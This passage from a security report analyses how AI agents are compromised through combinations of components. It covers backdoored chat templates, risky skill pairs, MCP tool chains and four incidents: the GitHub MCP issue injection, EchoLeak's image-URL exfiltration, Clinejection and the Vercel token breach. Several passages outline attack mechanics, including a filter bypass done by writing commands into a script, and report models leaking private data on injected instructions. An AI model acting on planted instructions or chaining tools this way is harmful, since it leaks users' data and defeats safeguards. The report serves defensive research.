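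The download may contain program code as well as weights, and companies often run this code when they fine-tune on their own machines. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) concerns backdoors in that code. These backdoors target details such as access keys and phone numbers, which attacks that guess how a text begins can hardly recover. In 2024, South Korea's privacy regulator found similar details, such as national ID and credit card numbers, in the training data of six AI providers. Because the code can contain a backdoor, it needs a node on the map separate from the weights.

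### A template and the model behind it

An open model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that converts a conversation into the format the model learned in training. The template marks who said what, inserts the system prompt, and runs every time someone uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates of 18 open models and left the weights unchanged. When the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

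Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the phrase. With the original template and no phrase, the models got 90% right on average. The phrase alone and the altered template alone each changed accuracy by only about two percentage points. Together, they reduced it to 15%.

This experiment isolates the cause more cleanly than the others in this section. It is weaker evidence that safe parts can be unsafe in combination, because the altered template is itself unsafe. Anyone who read the added lines, of which there are fewer than ten, would find an instruction to mislead the user, but people think of the template as formatting and seldom open the file.

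The same attack works on agents. In a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an altered template got two of three models to carry out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of cases. The third did so in only 19%, often failing because it ran out of room for its reasoning or because its reasoning covered only the user's task. Without the phrase, the rate was never above 0.8%. A defence that marks off untrusted text made no difference, because the hidden instruction came from the template and not from the documents the agent was reading. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a similar attack on text classification with six open and three closed models, with success rates of up to 100%. A language model asked to inspect the altered templates caught only a small fraction of them.

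A company could easily download such a file. Volunteers often compress an open model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, then repost it with the template and weights in the same file. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for open models, had more than 1.8 million files in the most common format of this kind. These files contain no proof that the original maker wrote the template, and the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed all the site's security scans. But the 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 different templates. The site could have someone review each template once and then recognise it by its digital fingerprint, so that only new templates would need review.

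On a map, the chat template needs its own node, with an origin, version and fingerprint, and an edge to every session that uses it. A single "model" node would hide an altered template, because someone who checked the weights would find them unchanged. In the support assistant, both sessions of wiring A run on the same model and so would normally use the same template. An altered template could therefore affect both the emails to customers and the notes on the staff screen.

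### Two skills in one session

A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as searching files or changing access rights. Skill stores normally check each skill on its own. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests of what such checks miss.

The first test has 150 cases, each with a skill that only looks things up and another that takes action. Harm occurs if the agent oversteps what it should do by using the action skill on something it found with the lookup skill. Xie and colleagues ran nine models with neither skill, one skill and both, five times per case. The rate of harm was 0% with only the lookup skill, 1.4% with only the action skill, and 33.6% with both skills and a neutrally worded task.

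That contrast is partly a result of the scoring, which counted a run as harmful only if the second skill acted on what the first had found. An agent with one skill could hardly produce a harmful run. The differences between models are more informative. With the same pairs of skills and the same tasks, the rate of harmful runs was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Newer models weren't always safer, since GPT-5.4 had a rate of only 4.4%, far below GPT-5.5's.

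In the second test, the agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. Five models installed it in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% when a reviewing skill had first vouched for it. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a perfect record with the neutral tasks in the first test, now installed the harmful skill every time. Again, one part was bad, and checking it separately might have caught it. The connection made the agent more willing to trust that part.

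The third test is the least convincing. Ten models had to approve or refuse risky requests, and the approval rate rose from 15.7% with unrelated background to 34.0% when another skill had supplied favourable advice. But ordinary background on the request, with no advice from any skill, raised it to 27.0%. In a subset of 52 cases, a skill that reported plain findings led to fewer approvals (18.4%) than the ordinary background (35.1%). So most of this effect seems to come from how models treat any relevant text, not from combining skills.

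Xie and colleagues wrote their own cases and ran them in a mock environment. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 real skills from two public stores. For each of eight kinds of harm, they picked 70 pairs of skills whose abilities would together be enough to cause it. One pair combined a skill that loads a project's settings, including its access keys, with a skill that sends data to a web address. About 98% of the skills they picked passed each of three security scanners.

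When the skills were unmodified and the prompt helped the agent connect the two skills, harm occurred with 27.9% of the pairs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini. These prompts contributed substantially to the harm. In the settings example, the prompt asked the agent to review the settings file and then test a connection to an outside address, but it did not ask for the keys.

Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs using ordinary prompts. The pairs they had picked for their abilities caused harm in 17.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for pairs picked because their descriptions resembled the target and 3.1% for random pairs. All the pairs came from the same stores, so the gap between 3.1% and 17.0% is good evidence that the particular combination matters.

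To show these risks, a map must record which skills share a session and what each can read, change, or send out. It also needs a "vouches for" edge wherever one skill's verdict affects whether the agent trusts another. The map should also include the session's model, because results for identical pairs differed widely across models.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of the training experiments used small models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues did much of their work on a model with 160 million. It's hard to say whether larger models would be safer. The theft of fine-tuning data worked better on the larger models in the test, and Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were easier to manipulate with an altered template. The skill tests did include leading commercial models,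 but newer ones have since replaced them.

The experimenters also chose their triggers, and a name like Michael separates the poisoned data from the clean data perfectly. Real data would rarely divide so neatly by accident. Clarke and colleagues suggest one way it could happen, though they haven't tried it. A developer might train a new model on the outputs of several specialised models, only one of which, such as a medical model, has learned an unwanted behaviour. Medical questions would then trigger that behaviour in the new model, and a test without any would miss it.

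The experiments also don't show what share of ordinary connections are dangerous, because the researchers nearly always began with a connection they expected to cause trouble. The random pairs of skills are the main exception, but people who want to automate a task pick skills that work together. The true rate might therefore be closer to the 17.0% for complementary pairs than to the 3.1% for random ones, although an agent's everyday tasks might never bring the two skills into contact. Finding the true rate requires looking at the tools and skills that people can actually install, as SkillReact does when it tests whether models act on risky sets of skills.

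## Counts of unsafe pathways in public tools and skills

Public directories offer tens of thousands of tools and skills that anyone can add to an agent. Nobody can review all the combinations by hand, so researchers have written programs that search for unsafe pathways. The resulting totals are hard to compare because some count single tools that could be used as part of an attack, while others count pairs or whole chains of tools.

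### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), a research group that the security company Snyk had recently bought, announced toxic flow analysis in July 2025. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would break a security rule, even if each tool is harmless alone. Unlike ordinary software, which calls functions in an order set by a programmer, an agent can call any of its tools in any order, depending on what the user asks and what earlier tools return.

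As Invariant Labs points out, a complete check would have to cover every combination of tools. Each tool is either in a combination or out of it, so n tools give 2ⁿ combinations. Ten tools give 1,024. Fifty tools, which an agent with half a dozen MCP servers could easily have, give about 10¹⁵.

Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps. The program first builds a flow graph of the sequences in which the agent might call its tools. The graph also records properties of each tool, such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data to an attacker. The program then identifies and scores the sequences that would lead to a violation. Neither announcement explains how the program calculates the score.

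Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two toxic flows by the roles that tools play in them:

- A data leak needs a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that reads private data and a "public sink", a tool that can get information to the attacker. This is the lethal trifecta.
- A destructive flow needs a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that does something irreversible, such as deleting files or sending money.

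A single tool can have several roles. Marking the roles makes the search manageable because, as in Spera's framework, the program has to list only the smallest dangerous combinations, which for a data leak have at most three tools. If eight of an agent's 50 tools read untrusted content, six read private data and four can send data out, there are at most 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 combinations to list. To find out whether any leak is possible, the program only has to check that each role has at least one tool.

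For the support assistant, the program would report a data leak in wiring B. It should report nothing for wiring A, unless it pools the two sessions' tools.

The result depends on accurate labels. A program would have missed the July 2026 leak from Claude unless it labeled the web-reading tool as a public sink. Wrong labels can also cause false alarms. For example, a program may label an email tool as a public sink, even though it can send messages only to the company's own staff, if the tool's description omits that restriction.

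Invariant Labs released the method as part of a free scanner, MCP-scan, now Snyk's *Agent Scan*. The scanner finds the agents on a computer, lists their MCP servers and skills, and checks them for toxic flows and other problems. It can also run in the background on a company's computers and report to the company's security team. Using it carries some risk because it sends the names and descriptions of tools to Snyk. To get those descriptions, it also has to start each local MCP server by running whatever command the configuration file contains. Snyk advises people to scan untrusted configurations in a sandbox.

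Another Snyk product, Evo Agent Guard, maps toxic flows from the record of what an agent did. In November 2025, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) described the method as still in its early stages. By April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) was calling it a primary technique for examining agents. Thoughtworks still rated it "Assess", which means worth exploring but not yet worth relying on.

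### A census of MCP tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of tools by role, covering 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. Its three roles closely match those in the data leak. Ingestion tools bring in outside text, such as web pages or social media posts. Privacy tools read files, messages or other private data, and network tools send text out.

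A language model read all of a server's tool descriptions together and proposed roles for each tool. Three reviewers then checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total.

The researchers then tested the flagged tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A program typed requests that named each tool, and a model and the three reviewers read the logs to see whether the tool had done what its role required. Where they could, the researchers planted fake secrets so that a leak would be easy to recognise. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) across 370 servers (27.2%).

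The fall from 5,666 to 1,062 partly reflects servers that were difficult to test, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. About 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that were hard to get, others needed databases or desktop programs, and some didn't run reliably. A tool that could leak data when a paying customer uses it may therefore have dropped out because the researchers couldn't open an account.

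Zhao and colleagues call a tool "exploitable" if it could perform at least one of the three steps, so an ordinary web fetcher qualifies. The 27.2% is therefore the share of servers that could contribute a step to an attack. There were 487 ingestion tools, 406 privacy tools and 190 network tools, with some overlap. Only two servers had all three roles, so very few could support a whole attack alone.

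The risk therefore depends on which servers people install together. The confirmed tools can fill the three roles in about 37.6 million ways. If someone picked servers from the census at random, five servers would cover all three roles about 4% of the time, and ten would about 21% of the time. People choose servers that are useful together, so the real share is probably higher. A web fetcher, a file reader and a Gmail tool cover all three roles, and they are a fairly normal set for office work.

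Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such chains work. They built ten, favouring popular servers. Nine randomly combined tools from different servers, and one used only tools from a Microsoft 365 server. They put malicious instructions in a web page or email and had Cursor read it while handling an ordinary request. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten trials. The attacks succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials.

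The chain that never worked led from a scraped web page to a work-planning board and then to a folder name in an online record collection. The researchers think the tools were too unrelated for the model to link them naturally. A scanner that looked only at roles would have given this chain the same warning as the chain that worked eight times out of ten.

Cursor approved every tool call automatically in these tests. A user who had to confirm each call might have stopped some of the attacks, but many people turn confirmation off. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users allowed everything automatically.

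The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tried one chain, from a web fetcher to a file reader to Gmail, with several models in five applications. The chain worked in 53 of 75 trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of the 75 trials on GPT-5 or the 75 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have since replaced all three models, so these rates are out of date.

### Searching the source code

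A tool's description can leave out what its code does, so Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched the source code of 10,121 MCP servers collected between April and July 2025, which had 90,200 tools in total. For every ordered pair of tools on a server (72 pairs if it has nine tools), their program, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to judge whether the first tool could supply something the second uses, such as a file, or make the second's action possible. The program then looks for chains of up to four tools that start from untrusted input and end in something harmful, and drafts an attack for each chain.

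One server, for example, had a tool that wrote files and another that ran commands but blocked dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. An attacker could use the first tool to write a blocked command into a script and the second to run the script. The filter checked only the command that started the script, so it would not block the dangerous command inside it.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved chains of tools. To find out how many were real, Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried the reported attacks by hand on an isolated machine. Of the 20 reported chain attacks in the sample, 19 worked. The researchers then tried the last tool of each working chain alone, and it never produced the same effect, which is good evidence that these dangers came from combining the tools.

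SCAN-MCP's filters for unsupported reports reduce false alarms but also remove some real chains. With the filters off, SCAN-MCP reported 96 chains on the same servers, and 27 of them worked. The filters removed 68 reports that the researchers couldn't confirm, along with eight of the working chains, which a security team would miss if it acted only on the filtered list.

The 19 working chains came from nine of the 100 servers. Because the sample was random, this suggests that at least several percent of public MCP servers contain a dangerous chain. That is a much larger share than in the census, where two of 1,360 servers had all three roles. But SCAN-MCP covers more kinds of harm than the census, including running commands and changing files. The analysts also called the tools themselves, so the count may include chains that a model would refuse to run.

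Servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of all the chain reports but none of the 20 that the researchers tested, so the sample gives little evidence about the largest servers. SCAN-MCP also leaves out chains that cross from one server to another, which users create when they combine products from different makers.

### SkillReact's count of risky pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often safe skills combine unsafely, which Spera's theorem doesn't show. They studied skills from ClawHub, a public store for the OpenClaw agent, and managed to download 1,520 of the 5,128 listed there.

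The SkillReact framework searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over the network, using credentials and starting programs. It then compares the capabilities with ten forbidden combinations. For instance, the "data exfiltration" combination consists of reading files and sending data over the network.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The other 651 did not, and they form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. SkillReact pooled the capabilities in each pair and flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Nearly 72% of the flagged pairs matched the data exfiltration pattern.

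This figure measures what a store would miss if it checked skills one at a time, which is less than the total risk on ClawHub. It excludes every pair containing a skill that SkillReact had already flagged, and those make up more than four-fifths of all possible pairs among the 1,520 skills.

The count also includes many false alarms. SkillReact finds capabilities by matching text, so it treats any web address as a sign of network access, even a link in the documentation. It can also take a phrase such as "no API keys needed" to mean that the skill uses credentials. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 skills, its labels agreed moderately well with the text matching on network access, but hardly better than chance on reading files. These two capabilities account for most of the flags.

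### How 22% shrinks to about 4%

To estimate how many flags were real, Wang and colleagues audited 200 hits, drawing 20 at random for each of the ten forbidden patterns. A hit is one pair of skills matching one pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each labeled every hit, and a human auditor who could see both labels made the final decision. A hit counted as real if both skills actually had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

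The auditor upheld 39 of the 200 hits. The share upheld ranged from one in 20 for reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a computer, to nine in 20 for privilege escalation, which gives a program more rights than it should have. Both patterns are rare, whereas data exfiltration accounted for 42.7% of all hits, and the auditor upheld only two of the 20 reviewed. Weighted by how common each pattern was, the overall rate was 18.2%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

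That rate applies to hits, and a pair can have several. A pair that matches the lethal trifecta pattern, for example, automatically matches data exfiltration and credential theft as well. Getting from the raw rate to an estimate for pairs takes several steps:

| Quantity | Number | Share of the 211,575 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs | 47,075 | 22.25% |
| Hits in those pairs | 78,878 | – |
| Real hits, at 18.2% | About 14,356 | – |
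| Risky pairs, if every real hit is in a different pair | About 14,356 | 6.78% |
| Risky pairs, if 18.2% of the flagged pairs are real | About 8,567 | 4.05% |

The 6.78% is a cap because every risky pair has at least one real hit, so there can't be more risky pairs than real hits. But it is projected from the audit, and the interval for the audited rate would put it anywhere from about 4.2% to 10.2%.

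The 4.05% figure comes from applying the rate for hits directly to pairs. That would be roughly right if the hits in each pair were either all real or all false, and if risky pairs had about as many hits as other flagged pairs. If risky pairs tend to have more hits, the true share could be lower than 4.05%, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

All these estimates depend on one person's judgement. The auditor agreed with the two models in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other, and upheld 23 of the 41 hits on which they disagreed, more than half of the 39 upheld in total. The share of the sample upheld could have ranged from 8%, if the auditor had rejected every disputed hit, to 28.5%, if the auditor had accepted them all. Wang and colleagues say the audit needs a second person, and a pass in which the auditor decides before seeing the models' verdicts.

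Even so, false alarms outnumber real risks. Suppose someone installs 20 skills chosen at random from the 651. SkillReact would flag about 42 of the 190 possible pairs, but at the 4.05% rate only about eight would be real risks. Most people would stop reading the warnings well before finding all eight.

Wang and colleagues propose checking each skill at installation, and warning the user or blocking the skill only if it completes a forbidden pattern that the skills already installed didn't match. The check takes less than a millisecond. It would avoid repeating the same warning for pair after pair, but it relies on the same text matching, so a stray web address could still trigger it.

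SCAN-MCP's 19 out of 20 and SkillReact's 18.2% aren't directly comparable because the two programs have different tasks. SCAN-MCP has to find a way for one tool to affect the next and then draft an attack, while SkillReact only checks that the capabilities are present. A team could use a broad check like SkillReact's to decide where to look, then trace the data in the source code before warning anyone.

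### The trial with no skills installed

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on a risky pair. They chose 13 pairs that matched the "dropper" pattern (downloading, saving and running a program). All the pairs shared one popular skill for Apple's Notes app. When they asked directly for a dropper, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued a command to download the program in all 39 trials and a command to run it in 36 of them.

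In a stricter repeat with three of the pairs, Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. But Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

These trials couldn't show whether the skills affected the result, so Wang and colleagues ran a control. They gave the same request to six models from other companies, three times each, and changed only the skills visible to the models.

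| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The Notes skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner only | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed. If the dangerous combination had made the models more likely to comply, compliance should have been highest with the dropper pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which actions a model can take, and that whether it takes them depends on the model.

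The control supports the part about the model much better than the part about reach. The request spelled out the harmful act, so the models didn't have to get the idea from the skills. The six models also had no working tools, and the researchers judged only whether the models' replies went along with the request, so a model with no skills could agree to download a program without being able to do it. In the Claude trials, the agent had a command line, which can download and run a program without either skill. None of these trials tested whether a risky pair makes harm possible that was impossible without it.

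A user who asks outright for a dropper also poses a different threat from a stranger who hides instructions in a document. In a smaller set of trials that described capabilities abstractly, models attempted the forbidden action in 17 of 81 cases, but in none of the 27 where the instruction was injected.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of complementary and random pairs of skills showed that combinations matter more when the request doesn't name the harm. *MCPHunt* (2026), a study of how data crosses between MCP servers, found that across five models, data ended up where a policy forbade it in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases. In a rough statistical comparison on part of the data, the kind of pathway accounted for 62.2% of the explanatory power and the choice of model for 32.0%.

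### What a risk score can mean

Xie and colleagues offer a simple way to keep the two influences apart. They write the risk of a path as

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given situation, and q is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. If an agent takes a path in one case out of ten and half of those cases end in harm, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

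A map shows whether the path exists. If it doesn't, a is zero and so is the risk, whichever model the company uses. If it does, a and q depend on the model, the request and any safeguards, so they can't be determined from the map alone. Zhao and colleagues' chain from a web fetcher to a file reader to Gmail would get the same map score whichever model ran it, but it never worked on GPT-5 and worked in most trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

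A company can therefore use a score computed from its map to decide which paths to examine first, but it shouldn't read the score as a probability. To estimate the probability, it would have to attack its own agent along the highest-scoring paths, using its actual model and confirmation settings, and repeat the tests whenever either changes.

A score of zero is more informative, provided the map is complete. The public counts can't show that a particular installation is safe, because SkillReact looked only for its ten forbidden patterns and SCAN-MCP looked only within single servers.

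## Incidents in which the connection was the weakness

The public counts cover potential attack paths. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, someone used such a path, and the people who found the weakness or suffered from it published first-hand accounts. Two were demonstrations staged by researchers, and two were real break-ins. Two questions apply to each case: would a map drawn beforehand from configuration have contained the path, and which single connection, if removed, would have broken it?

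### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change any repository the user's access token covers. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers hid instructions in one of these issues.

They used a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They connected it to Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop app and asked the model to look at the game's open issues. The model read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America.

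- public issue → session → public pull request
- private repositories → session

No outsider lost anything, and Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code. The server read an issue, read a repository and opened a pull request, as designed. The model failed by following a stranger's instructions. The user had a chance to stop the attack, because the app asks for approval of each tool call by default. The report describes one successful run and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack path existed but not how often an attack would work.

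A map drawn from configuration could have shown the whole path, because the token's permissions determine which repositories the agent can read and write. The map would need separate nodes for public and private repositories, however. With a single node for GitHub, the data would appear to leave GitHub and return to it, which looks harmless.

Any session that reads public issues should have no connection to private repositories. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits each session to one repository, but this would also block legitimate work across two, such as copying a fix from a private project to a public one.

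GitHub chose a narrower fix. In August 2025, it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain credentials, unless the user overrides the block (GitHub, 2025). The company acknowledges that this won't stop leaks of other data, so the salary and the moving plans would still have leaked.

Some later papers treat this demonstration as a theft. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a "GitHub MCP Data Heist" in which "attackers contributed malicious files to public GitHub repositories". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes access to private GitHub repositories in a list of recent incidents. Both appear to mean the Invariant Labs case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) avoids the problem by grading each piece of evidence and not counting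 a successful attack in a controlled environment as an incident.

### An image that carries data out

In January 2025 the security company Aim found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could send data out, through a flaw Aim named EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chat messages. Outsiders can't use it, and at the time it couldn't send email on its own, so a leak like this had seemed impossible.

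*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. A stranger sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen data. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, so the data leaves without a click.

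Three safeguards should have stopped this, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how each failed:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
- The browser could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

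The full path was therefore much longer than the one through GitHub:

- outside email → mailbox → session → answer → browser → Teams service → attacker's server
- internal files and messages → session

This was also a demonstration. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content.

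Some of the parts in this incident were faulty on their own, unlike the GitHub server. The link filter had an ordinary bug. It is harder to say whether the Teams service was faulty, because fetching an outside page is useful for previews and became dangerous only when an AI's answers could trigger it.

A customer's map would have shown the entry point and the data, because the company knows that outsiders can email its staff and that Copilot reads their mail, but it would have ended at the employee's screen. Ravia knew of no setting a customer could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft could have mapped more, since it wrote the list of approved domains. But that list records only which services the browser may contact. Whether a service then contacts someone else depends on how it works, so a map drawn from configuration would probably have missed that connection too.

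Cutting the connection from the Teams service to the outside would have blocked this path, but Aim had also found weaker versions of the attack. One went through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and needed the victim to accept an invitation, while another needed the victim to click a link. The only single cut that would stop all of them is to keep outside email out of sessions that hold internal data. That would make Copilot less useful, because an employee could no longer ask it to compare a supplier's email with the contract.

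A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described the same kind of leak. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site, and Copilot follows instructions contained in the link's address. It searches the victim's mailbox and puts what it finds into an image address. The data left through Bing, which was also an approved domain that fetched outside addresses. A filter neutralised the image, but only after the browser had started to load it.

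Varonis considers every step necessary to the attack. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The researchers advise treating any approved service that fetches user-supplied addresses as a route by which data could leave. Anyone who had checked every approved service for this after EchoLeak would have had a good chance of identifying Bing as such a route.

### A cache between a bot and a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. In December 2025, its makers added a Claude-based bot to their GitHub project to reply to new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the bot could run commands. Cline's makers limited the damage the bot could do directly by letting it read the project's code but not change it, and by giving it no credentials for publishing software.

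The bot did have access to a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs needn't download them every time. The job that published Cline's nightly test versions used the same cache, and it did hold publishing credentials. A stranger who controlled the bot could tamper with the cached files, and the nightly job would then run them.

- issue title → bot → shared cache → nightly job → attacker
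- publishing credentials → nightly job

*Clinejection* (2026) is an account by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness. He reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public store that distributes Cline's command-line tool.

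On 17 February an unknown party used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which remained the current version for about eight hours. It also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not requested. The Hacker News (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads.

The compromise did little harm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) found no stolen user data and no malicious code in the altered version, but whoever held the credential could have published a much more harmful version.

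The evidence for the first step is weaker than the headlines suggest. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job from late January. He calls the bot the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite, reporting that the attacker found Khan's test code before Khan had published it and used it against the bot.

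The bot was clearly faulty on its own. Cline now says that giving a model command-line access while it reads strangers' text is like giving that access to every GitHub user. But without the cache, the only credential directly at risk would have been Cline's key for using Claude. The cache, which worked as GitHub intended, connected the bot to the software on other people's computers.

Of the four paths, this one would have been the easiest to leave off a map. As Khan explains, any automated job can read and write the cache, even if its configuration has no caching step. A map drawn from Cline's files would have had an edge from the cache to the nightly job but none from the bot to the cache, so a search would not have connected the two halves of the path. To find it, the person drawing the map would have had to know GitHub's rule and add an edge between every job and the cache by default.

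Cline removed the connection from the cache to the nightly job on 9 February. Doing so earlier would have protected the credentials, but someone had probably taken them by then. Once they were stolen, the only connection worth cutting was the one from the stolen credential to npm, and Cline believed it had cut it. Its staff had checked a management page that listed no active credentials, but the exposed one still worked. A map built from that page would have contained the same mistake. Cline now tests the credential itself and has stopped using long-lived npm credentials.

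### An employee's "Allow All"

The web hosting company Vercel disclosed a more damaging break-in in April 2026. It began at another company, Context, whose AI office suite had agents that could act in a user's other applications. The user gave Context permission to enter those applications, and Context kept a token as proof of that permission.

Context's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March an intruder got into Context's cloud systems, probably took some users' access tokens, and apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and documents. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Vercel account, moved into internal systems and decrypted settings that customers had stored there.

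- Context's systems → token → employee's Google account → employee's Vercel account → internal systems
- customers' stored settings → internal systems → attacker

Vercel called these settings "non-sensitive" because nobody had marked them as sensitive, but they could include database passwords and access keys. The company told the affected customers, whom it describes as a limited subset, to replace them. It has since strengthened the default protections for stored settings and made its activity logs easier to use. It closed the incident in October, by which time Context had already shut down the product.

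Neither company reports that anyone tricked a model, so the case is not evidence about prompt injection. The AI tool mattered because its agents needed standing permission to work in other applications, and the intruder could use that permission without going through an agent.

Considered on their own, Context's systems were at fault because an intruder got into them. Context also points to Vercel's Google settings, which let an employee grant such broad access, though Context has an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

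Whether a map would have shown the path depends on the records used to build it. Vercel was not a Context customer, so a list of suppliers or approved AI tools would have left Context out. But Google Workspace administrators can see which outside applications their staff have connected, and Vercel now urges them to check for Context's. A map built from those records would have included the connection from Context to the employee's account, and removing that connection would have broken the path. The public description of the incident is too brief to judge whether any map would also have shown how one employee's account led to customers' passwords.

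### Which cases become public

These cases are far from a random sample, because researchers choose what to attack and favour popular products and new kinds of weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. A burst like that depends on what researchers are looking at as well as on how weak the agents are. Invariant Labs, Aim and Varonis sell or sold security products, and their reports also serve as advertising.

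Victims have less reason to publish, and some may never learn of the theft. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the attacker could use the email to tell Copilot not to mention where the answer came from. Real thefts of this kind could be more common than the public record suggests.

The GitHub, Copilot and Cline paths all depended on a model following a stranger's instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in all of Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's project. Newer models have made these three paths less dangerous, but a better model would have made no difference at Vercel.

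Hindsight also makes the paths look easier to find than they were. Each drawing above shows only the few edges that mattered, whereas a real company's map could have thousands. A reviewer who saw an edge from Cline's cache to its nightly job in December 2025 would have had no particular reason to examine it further. The GitHub case is the only one in which the researchers report searching for unsafe pathways first. Invariant Labs found the flow with its own analyser and then built the demonstration. This is one success, reported by the tool's maker, and the report doesn't include the number of false alarms the analyser raised.

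To learn how much a map helps, researchers would need to compare break-ins at organisations that keep one with break-ins at similar organisations that don't. Nobody has published such a comparison, or a count of mapped systems that attackers broke into. The first-hand reports on these four cases don't mention whether the companies had a map.

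## Standard formats for recording connections, and how completely they are filled in

Mapping those four attack paths in advance would have required piecing them together from configuration files, admin pages and knowledge of how each product works. This would be easier if every supplier described its part of a system in the same machine-readable format, because a customer could then load all the records into one graph and search it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to make this possible by recording an AI system's components and, in the better formats, the relations between them. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two most common bill-of-materials formats for ordinary software, now have fields for AI.

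### How SPDX records a connection

An SPDX file has one entry for each asset, with its own identifier, and a separate entry for each connection. Leaving out the entry's own identifier and the details of who wrote it and when, the link between the support assistant's fine-tuned model and the customer archive would look like this:

```
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "support-model-v2",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
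  "to": ["customer-archive-april"],
  "completeness": "incomplete"
}
```

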